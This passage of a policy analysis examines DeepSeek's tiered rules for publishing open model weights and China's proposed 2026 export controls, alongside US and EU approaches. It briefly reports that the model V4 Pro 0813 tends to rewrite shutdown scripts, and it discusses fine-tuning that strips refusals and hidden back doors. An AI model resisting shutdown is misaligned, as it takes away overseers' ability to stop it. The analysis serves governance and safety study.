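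Press accounts differ on what DeepSeek compares. 程 says it compares risk, 刘 says capability, and 观察者网 says benchmark scores. Capability is the safest of the three measures for downloadable weights. If DeepSeek instead compared risk and counted refusals as reducing it, a capable model with strong refusals could be placed in L1, and anyone could then retrain it to remove the refusals.

### A hypothetical model in the tiers

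Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model and scores its dangerous abilities out of 100. All the figures are invented.

| Risk area | Strongest downloadable model | New model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 50 | 58 | 75 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 60 | 52 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 66 | 65 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 45 | 60 | L2 |

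The new model's weights face the L3 condition because it reaches the closed model's level in manipulation, even though it is ordinary at chemistry. DeepSeek doesn't use an overall ranking, which would place the new model well behind the frontier, with an average score of about 55 compared with about 68 for the closed model.

DeepSeek would decide separately whether to offer the model as a hosted service. It could find that its filters catch most attempts at mass persuasion and offer the model online straight away. Before releasing the weights, it would analyse the model against the red lines in the three areas rated L2 or L3, and it would have to document a margin of safety for manipulation.

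The analysis might show no such margin. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists pausing the release, substituting another version and removing the dangerous ability among DeepSeek's options when the remaining risk is unacceptable. If DeepSeek retrained the model and its manipulation score fell to 60, the model would drop to L2 in that area, and the committee could approve the weights without the documented margin.

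The retraining could be a weak fix if somebody else could reverse it. DeepSeek partly anticipates this at L2 by prioritizing mitigations that still work after release. These would include removing dangerous material before the main training, but not a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

V4 Pro 0813, a real model, shows a different gap. Concordia AI judged it less capable than the best open models in every area, which would put it in L1 throughout, at least when compared with the models available in November. Its tendency to rewrite shutdown scripts wouldn't change its tier, because the tier depends on how the model compares with others and not on its tendencies alone. Evaluators would still record the behaviour, but it wouldn't trigger a red-line analysis by itself.

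### How the baseline can drift

The strongest downloadable model gets stronger whenever any developer publishes a better one. Take a hypothetical model that scores 45% on ExploitBench, the test of turning known browser flaws into attacks. In mid-August 2026 it would have been well above Kimi K3, which scored 32%, and DeepSeek would have had to treat it as L2. By the end of the month Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which scored 52% in the Japanese test. The same model would then have been L1 for cyberattacks, with no red-line analysis and no vote by the committee. (Different institutes produced these scores, but the gaps are too wide for that to matter much.)

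This is the right answer by the logic of marginal risk, because the hypothetical model adds less risk once GLM-5.3 is out. But it also gives a developer that finds the L2 conditions burdensome a reason to wait for a competitor to publish first.

Red lines are supposed to stop the accumulation, since an intolerable outcome stays intolerable whatever other companies release. They work reasonably well for DeepSeek's own advances, because a DeepSeek release can increase the capabilities available for download only if it beats the strongest open model, and any model that does so is at least L2 and gets the analysis.

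But another company may publish a model that is already past a red line. A slightly weaker DeepSeek model could also be past it and still count as L1. DeepSeek's general promise not to proceed when the remaining risk is unacceptable might rule out such a model, but without a red-line analysis, the evaluators would have less reason to notice the risk.

For each hazard, DeepSeek's assessors are to record severity, likelihood, uncertainty and its sources, marginal contribution and cumulative contribution, according to 程. Recording the cumulative contribution bears directly on the warning by Bengio and colleagues that small increases can add up. It remains unclear how large a cumulative contribution would block a release. In 2025, Bengio had suggested a fixed ceiling, but a company could record the running total without setting one.

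The standard set by closed models also moves, and the argument from marginal risk does not support reclassifying an open model when it does. If a closed developer makes a large advance and keeps its model behind strong safeguards, an open model can immediately go from L3 to L2 even though what criminals can obtain has not changed.

A model's level also depends heavily on which closed models DeepSeek compares it with. CAISI found that GLM-5.3 scored 61% on ExploitBench. That score would have made it L3 compared with Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 57%, and L2 compared with the unnamed American models that averaged 76% in July.

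### Retrained copies and the safety margin

赵 explains that the tests without guardrails are meant to approximate the model's real condition once outsiders have the weights. The tests approximate what an honest user gets, but they are much less informative about a hostile user, who can train the refusals away. None of the press accounts describes a test in which DeepSeek retrains its own model for harmful uses, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and as Tse and colleagues recommend.

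DeepSeek warned of this danger in its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, saying that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's built-in protections. In the accompanying safety report, it acknowledged that open release creates a risk of misuse, and it rated R1 moderately safe on its own and considerably safer with the risk controls of its hosted service. The December policy makes that comparison a condition of release, which is a real advance, but the reported tests still do not include the fine-tuning attack that DeepSeek had described.

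This weakens the L3 condition in particular. A safety margin is the distance between a model's remaining risk and a red line, and for published weights it has to cover whatever other people later add to the model. That margin can disappear quickly. In the Lyptus study, a bigger token budget alone raised the length of hacking tasks GPT-5.3 Codex could complete from 3.1 hours of human work to 10.5. If the red line were eight hours, an evaluator who stopped at the smaller budget would record a margin of 4.9 hours for a model that was already 2.5 hours past the line.

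Test software can fail too, as it did in the Japanese institute's first run of GLM-5.3. If DeepSeek had made the same mistake with one of its own models, it would have assigned that model to L1 and skipped the closer analysis that might have exposed the error.

DeepSeek sets no numerical limits for the margin and relies on expert judgement. This is defensible because the framework describes red lines as combinations of a deployment environment, a threat source and an enabling capability, which no single score captures. DeepSeek uses those three dimensions but leaves out societal resilience, which Tse and colleagues added for open weights in November. Its assessors can therefore judge how dangerous a model is without considering whether the people it reaches could cope with the harm.

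### Can DeepSeek undo a release?

According to press accounts, DeepSeek acknowledges that it loses much of its control after publishing weights. The accounts do not quote it as saying that released copies cannot be recalled, but several of its rules make most sense if a release is permanent, including the separate approval for weights, the preference for lasting mitigations and the suggestion of a staged release.

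After releasing a model's weights, DeepSeek plans to follow news and research about its models and accept reports through a public contact channel. It would learn about problems this way but couldn't fix copies already in use.

Its licence terms offer little more. 程 reports that licences and acceptable-use terms will cover the hazards in the policy, but ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT License. That licence lists no forbidden uses, so DeepSeek would have to set any limits on use elsewhere. Such limits might restrain a company that wants to protect its reputation, but they are unlikely to restrain a ransomware gang.

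### Who checks the decision

DeepSeek's internal AI ethics committee must approve the release of any L2 or L3 model's weights. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also keeps the people who evaluate a model organisationally separate from those who manage its release.

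The separation protects the tests better than the decision, because people from the model and product teams sit on the committee that votes, and they presumably want their work to reach users. No regulator or outside auditor has to agree. 刘 doubts that AI companies will keep safety promises they wrote themselves when those promises conflict with business.

Outsiders will at least see more of DeepSeek's risk assessments than before. DeepSeek now promises that the model card for every general-purpose release will confirm that the company assessed the model, list the risk areas, summarise the results, including any outside evaluation, and give its reasons for publishing. In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. DIGITIMES noted that details of the evaluation's scope and timing were unavailable,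 and quoted Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore non-profit, who contrasted Chinese companies' discretion with American companies' published risk reports.

DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish the full analysis of the safety margin. A hospital or a foreign regulator would learn that the company had found the margin sufficient, but might have no way to check the calculation. ChinaTechNews suggests that organisations under rules such as the European Union's AI Act may still have to run their own tests before using the weights in high-risk settings.

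### Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba

Other Chinese developers have mostly acted case by case. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks. Under DeepSeek's rules, the model would have been at least L2 in cyberattacks. At L2, a developer must consider a staged release but doesn't have to carry one out, so Z.ai did more than L2 requires. But two weeks gives defenders little time, and DeepSeek's L3 rule could keep weights private for as long as the margin is missing.

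Moonshot AI set its target date for releasing Kimi K3's weights at most 11 days after the launch of the hosted service. By the target date, the British and American institutes had found the model's safeguards against hacking ineffective, so anyone who later downloaded Kimi K3 got a model with weak built-in limits.

观察者网 reports that Alibaba, which publishes Qwen, and Tencent have each said they will reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models to limit the risks of open release. If they do this during training, the change will come with every download, unlike a waiting period or a server-side filter. But a large reduction would make Qwen worse at coding, and retraining might undo a small one.

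DeepSeek's December rules provide for summarising outside evaluations in the model card, but the press accounts mention no requirement to obtain one before publishing a model. Tencent did obtain one before publishing its Hy4 model.

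## Chinese policy on open weights and the 2026 export-control proposal

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba set their own limits on publishing weights, but Graham Webster wrote for Tech Policy Press in August 2026 that Beijing can stop a release by legal or other means. So far it has let releases continue, and Chinese leaders, companies and scholars give several reasons for allowing them. In October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls under which some developers would need a licence before publishing a model.

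### Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai

President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), he told the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also warned that AI was "advancing at a staggering speed" and called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep it secure.

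Webster disagrees with some foreign observers, who took the first remark to mean that China would keep publishing weights whatever the risk. Xi offered four views on international AI development. The first concerned openness and the second "security and controllability". Neither idea was new. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, before the current wave of language models, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI already give development and security equal emphasis. Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. That seems right, because the speech doesn't settle any particular case. In August, for example, officials could have quoted Xi to argue either for or against Z.ai publishing GLM-5.3.

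"Controllability" is ambiguous too. Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control, which AI researchers usually take to mean that people can no longer direct a system. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Webster cites, notes that the word has wider meanings in this speech. It might include a state's control over a technology that others want.

Open weights were on the agenda at a safety forum that Concordia AI held during the Shanghai conference. The Chinese and foreign speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. In September, Concordia AI published an article titled "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?" on how China weighs the risks and benefits of open weights.

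### The case for publishing

The argument Chinese leaders make most often in public for open weights is that they give developing countries access to AI. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in the city and aims to narrow the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up more than a decade ago, though anyone can already download Chinese open-weight models, while the bank's loans take years to negotiate.

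Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, says China could benefit from its open models because countries that adopt them will "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules". This may be optimistic. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen under a permissive licence, which let it do so without adopting any Chinese rules, and it could retrain the model to change anything it disliked.

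Chinese media also point to adoption abroad. 证券日报's *中国开源大模型如何真正实现“价值出海”？* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese securities newspaper, puts total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. That exceeds the world's population, so many must be repeat or automated downloads. 人民日报海外版's *中国模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (2026), from the overseas edition of the People's Daily, offers a better sign of influence. It describes foreign AI companies that take Kimi or DeepSeek weights, train them further and sell the result as their own product. Meinhardt and colleagues explain that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appealed to users because they were free, adaptable, fairly cheap to run and good enough, even if users didn't think them the best models for every purpose.

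The shortage of chips gives China another reason to publish model weights. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China has 5% of America's computing power and is two years behind as a result. Cheung and Wang estimate that America's four biggest technology companies spent $350 billion or more on AI in 2025, while their Chinese rivals spent less than $40 billion combined. Webster notes that a company with few processors struggles to serve its users while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own machines, and outside developers can improve it at no cost to the company.

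Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can tune their hardware to a leading model without waiting for its developer's permission. Their hardware still lags far behind Nvidia's, and Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Wang Graylin calls the shortage a managed condition and no longer a crisis, though engineers at the laboratories have to spend time adapting models to Chinese chips.

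AISI found that open models trailed in hacking by four to seven months, much less than Liang's figure of two years. The figures measure different things, and a founder speaking to investors has some reason to stress a shortage of computing power. But Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has also said the gap with American models may not have narrowed at all.

Chinese scholars also make an argument about sovereignty. Gu Lingyun of Peking University calls open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". A Chinese bank that depends on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad and can lose the service suddenly. A Chinese closed model would keep the data at home, but its owner could still end the bank's access. If the bank holds the weights, it can run the model offline and test it on confidential records. The main attraction for the bank is that nobody can take its copy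 away, the same irreversibility that worries Bengio and colleagues.

Open weights also let outsiders check a model, which matters to companies that foreigners distrust. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". Customers who have the weights can test the model for as long as they like, though their tests may still miss a hidden back door.

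Not all Chinese companies find these arguments convincing. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max without publishing it. Z.ai kept its own flagship closed in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed its managers' minds. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in The Strategist, draws on conversations with technicians at Moonshot, who said that the research team favoured openness while the marketing team wanted the revenue of a closed model. Some of China's openness is therefore a business decision that companies could reverse without a government order.

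### The case for limits

Advocates of openness often argue for limits too. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, Gu presented open weights as sovereign infrastructure but also warned that nobody can recall or track them. Zhang Huibin, who hopes that open models will spread Chinese rules, wants the government to regulate them in tiers. So do Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhou led the drafting of a Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, an expert proposal without official standing.

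Chen Bing of Nankai University gave the most concrete version of the proposal at the roundtable. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file paperwork with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face substantive export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that relates to national security would in principle stay closed or be opened only within a strictly controlled group.

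Huang Li, whose research had support from a major national social science project, proposes a "negative list" of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone find flaws in computer systems or work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons.

Taken literally, the part of Huang's list about software flaws would ban DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, because all three can help a user find or exploit such flaws. Without a threshold, the list would stop most of China's leading releases. It also doesn't compare new models with those already available, so it would ban a new model even if criminals already had a stronger one.

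Chen's scheme has a different weakness. It sorts technology largely by its importance to China, but a strategically valuable model is not necessarily dangerous in a criminal's hands. A small model trained to write ransomware could be very harmful and have no strategic value.

Reuters reported on 7 July that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to The Wire China. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the curbs might cover both open and closed models, and that officials raised the possibility of making the theft or leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. Such an offence would protect a technology's owner but would do little to stop a hacker from using weights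 the owner chose to publish.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would be enough to make Beijing restrict open-weight releases. China checks people's identities when they go online and monitors the platforms where they could reach a large audience. Running the best models at full capacity can also require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger, though evidently not yet a sufficient one.

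### What Announcement No. 48 requires

China's commerce and science ministries jointly issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026 (商务部, 2026). It contains a proposal and a duty that took effect immediately.

The proposal would revise China's catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. Nobody may export a banned technology, but exporters can apply for a licence for a restricted one. The ministries want to add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Of these 40, 14 would be banned and 26 restricted, 谢 and 黄 (2026) report for Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. The public could comment until 15 November. The announcement gives no date for the final version.

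Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone who wants to export a listed technology must first register on a ministry website, even if the export has already begun. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the spokesperson's answers in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Registration is less demanding than licensing, and the announcement lists no grounds on which the ministry could refuse a registration.

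An exporter must register before selling a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, or passing control of it to a foreign owner. The ministry can require registration in other cases. Publishing weights most naturally counts as licensing, because an open licence lets people anywhere use them.

The registration form is poorly suited to open-weight releases. A company must state the recipient, the destination, the technology's use and the expected value of the export. This is easy for a company supplying a model to one bank in Jakarta, but a company uploading the same model to Hugging Face would have to write that anyone, anywhere, could use it for any purpose without paying. The ministry would learn that a release was coming, but almost nothing about who would have the model.

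DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) translates this as having "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which suggests that the ministry had granted permission. The Chinese wording describes only completing a formality and making a release. Neither company immediately replied to questions from Reuters.

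### Which models the draft covers

The draft catalogue sorts AI technologies by several unrelated tests. These are the ones most relevant to models and their weights:

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Banned |
| Large models trained on "important data", whatever their size | Restricted |
| Models with more than 2 trillion parameters | Restricted |
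| High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Banned |
| Other agents above a set level of performance | Restricted |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Banned |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Restricted |

The business outlet Caixin (财新网) reports the limit of 2 trillion parameters in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) lists the bans on agents and on models trained on core data. In Chinese law, core data is the most sensitive information about national security and the economy, and important data is the category below it.

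Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is over the size limit. DeepSeek's R1, with 685 billion, and Qwen3-235B are far below it. DeepSeek registered anyway, perhaps because a newer model met one of the tests or as a precaution, since exporters have to judge for themselves whether the rules apply.

Press reports also describe an alternative limit of 10²⁶ operations of training compute. A standard approximation for the compute used in training is

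operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. Take an invented model with 3 trillion weights that uses 60 billion at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens. It needs about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a seventh of the limit, but it is well over the limit on size. Another invented model has only 400 billion weights, uses all of them for every token and trains on 50 trillion tokens. It needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so it exceeds the compute limit while being a fifth of the size that would restrict it on the other test.

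The two limits therefore cover different models, and neither measures danger directly. Removing all material on pathogens from the training data would hardly change either number, and a model of 1.9 trillion weights trained specifically for hacking could stay below both limits.

The two cyber entries come closer to a test of danger, but their scope is uncertain. "AI-assisted discovery of software flaws" could cover only dedicated tools, or also any general model that finds such flaws well. On the broad reading, the ministries would restrict GLM-5.3. The narrow reading is more likely, because the ministry's spokesperson describes the list as precise and limited, with technical specifications for most entries.

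### Automatic licences for open releases

The ministries' controls do not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers, so Kimi K3 is exempt despite its size. Moonshot will need a licence to publish another model above 2 trillion parameters after the catalogue takes effect, but the licence will be automatic, which in trade law means that officials grant it to anyone who files the application correctly. The spokesperson says that companies will in most cases be able to export as soon as they file (即报即出).

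The exemption for public technology is sensible, since nobody can enforce an export control on weights that people abroad already have. The automatic licence for future releases is harder to explain as a measure against misuse. A restricted model can reach foreign users in several ways:

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft | Who can still limit misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer offers access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls on technology exports | The developer |
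| Developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible | The developer |
| Developer installs a copy for a foreign customer | Ordinary licence | The customer, for its own copy |
| Developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence | Each person who runs a copy |

The first three routes are in a reasonable order. The spokesperson justifies the automatic licence for a company's own cloud on the grounds that the risk there is relatively controllable. But publishing the weights also gets an automatic licence, even though the risk is then least controllable. A company could face a full review before installing a model for one hospital in Malaysia, yet get a licence on request to publish the same model worldwide, which would make it available to that hospital too.

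The ministry explains that it wants to support an open-source innovation system. The arrangement makes sense as industrial policy and as help for developing countries, but officials give up the chance to examine an open release at the only stage when they could prevent it.

The banned technologies are probably an exception. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that banned technologies are not allowed to leave China and that only restricted ones can be licensed. If the rule also applies to open release, nobody could lawfully publish a model trained on core data.

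### Misuse, secrecy or technological advantage

The ministry cites misuse among its reasons and says it aims to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. Its spokesperson says that AI-driven malicious code could be turned against critical infrastructure, defence or government systems, and could harm both China and humanity if non-state actors or other malicious groups obtained it. The spokesperson also offers to work with other countries on the risks of AI proliferation and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues could accept most of these points.

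Other parts of the list have different purposes. The ban on models trained on core data looks like a measure to protect secrets. A model can memorise parts of its training data, and someone with the weights can keep trying to extract that data for years, which is a good reason to keep the model private even if it is useless to criminals. The draft would also control techniques for designing AI chips and for connecting processors in large clusters, which are of little use to a fraud gang but might be useful to a rival chipmaker.

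Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) shows the interest in technological advantage more plainly. Chinese analysts told the newspaper that China once mainly imported technology but now also exports it, so it needs to update its export-control list regularly to keep core technologies from leaving the country.

The ministries plan to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, which also suggests a concern with protecting a technological lead. A country protecting a lead has no reason to guard something its rivals already have. The rule also partly fits an argument from marginal risk, because controlling a model adds little safety once foreigners can get a better one elsewhere. But an old hacking tool can still do harm, and nobody would remove it from a list meant to prevent misuse merely because it was old.

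The announcement also uses "security" in more than one sense. The spokesperson cites national security as a reason for controlling solar technology, because it is used in spacecraft, defence and unmanned equipment. The spokesperson makes a much more direct safety argument for controlling pathogen technology, based on human health and biosecurity, but this technology is listed among the biomedical items. None of the AI entries that the ministry singles out in its explanation is a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the kind of model Huang's negative list would target.

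On balance, the malicious-code ban fits a concern about misuse, while most of the rest of the proposal better fits the aim of protecting data and technology. The conclusion is firmer for open weights, because the size limit would bring a large open model under the controls, but the automatic licence would allow its export without any assessment of what it could do.

### Does the draft end open release?

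Foreign readers of the draft disagree about what it means for open weights. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that republished The Wire China's article, sees a "potential shift" away from China's long support for them. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now. Concordia AI concludes in its newsletter that the controls are "not the end of open weight".

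Yuyuan Tantian presents the controls as drawing boundaries and says that most AI technology will remain free to export. The account is affiliated with CCTV and would be expected to defend the policy, but some of its details are informative. Officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026. Liu Hongmei and Liu Jing, another lawyer involved, said that the AI entries changed over several months as the industry developed, and that the published version reflected many concerns companies had raised. The ministry also devoted more of its explanation to what it would not control than to what it would.

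This account fits the change between July and October. In July, officials were reportedly considering banning the public release of the most advanced models, but the October draft gives open releases an automatic licence. The draft is also milder than Chen's scheme, which would require frontier models to pass a security assessment before publication.

The draft's text therefore supports Concordia AI's reading. DeepSeek's and MiniMax's releases also support it, but they are only two cases, both reported by the same state-affiliated account.

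Thorbecke's point still holds, though. If the ministries adopt the draft, developers of restricted models will have to notify the government before they publish, and a change in administrative policy can turn an automatic licence into an ordinary one without a new law. If a Chinese developer finished a model in 2027 that could break into a well-defended network, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's test, it would file an application under the current draft and then publish the model. Officials who wanted to stop the release would have the application, but the draft does not require them to test the model or specify which results should concern them.

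In the final catalogue, the ministries could keep the automatic licence, limit it to models below some level of ability, or require a safety assessment with the application. DeepSeek has already described such an assessment in the December policy it posted and then took down, and TC260 is preparing a standard for grading AI risks that officials could use. Without such an assessment or standard, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a slow or refused licence reflected a fear of misuse or a wish to keep a good model at home.

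### American and European policy

The US government also promotes open models, and has urged American companies to release "leading open models founded on American values". *Flooding the AI Frontier*, by bturtel, quotes this phrase and links OpenAI's release of gpt-oss to competition from Chinese open weights. The US aim resembles Zhang Huibin's "using technology to carry rules", although the rules differ.

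In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world. Like the Chinese draft, the rule exempted published weights and would have made it harder for a company to give weights to one foreign customer than to everybody. The government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026 that the United States still had no legal tool for controlling weights.

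The United States has gone further than China's draft, which would not control foreign access to models through an API or app. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, RANE reports. It soon revoked the order, according to the Shenzhen city government's trade bulletin (深圳市商务发展促进中心, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报*, 6 July 2026). Those few weeks gave anyone who shares Gu's worries about sovereignty a good reason to hold their own weights.

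The European Union's AI Act exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model's weights under a free licence from some documentation duties. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the compute limit reported for China. The hypothetical model with 3 trillion weights would exceed the European threshold. Its developer could still publish it but would have to evaluate it and reduce the risks, whereas the Chinese draft attaches no such duty to the automatic licence.

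Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks, with tiers between full openness and full closure. Chen also proposes tiers, but in Özcan and colleagues' version a model would move towards openness by passing a safety assessment, regardless of its importance to the country that made it.

The newest American debate is about importing open models. Chan, in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, describes an argument in Washington and Silicon Valley over open-source AI, which Chinese companies now dominate. Cheung and Wang report that by July 2026 people in Washington were discussing labels that show where a model comes from and bans on open models from particular countries. The Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 American start-ups, asked the government not to block access to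 Chinese models, according to *Cutting-off Access to Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Sparks Alarm Among U.S. Firms* (Tang, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper. Tang argues that a ban would strengthen the largest American companies and give them less reason to cut prices. A ban would restrict law-abiding start-ups in California, but anyone who had already downloaded GLM-5.3 would still have it.
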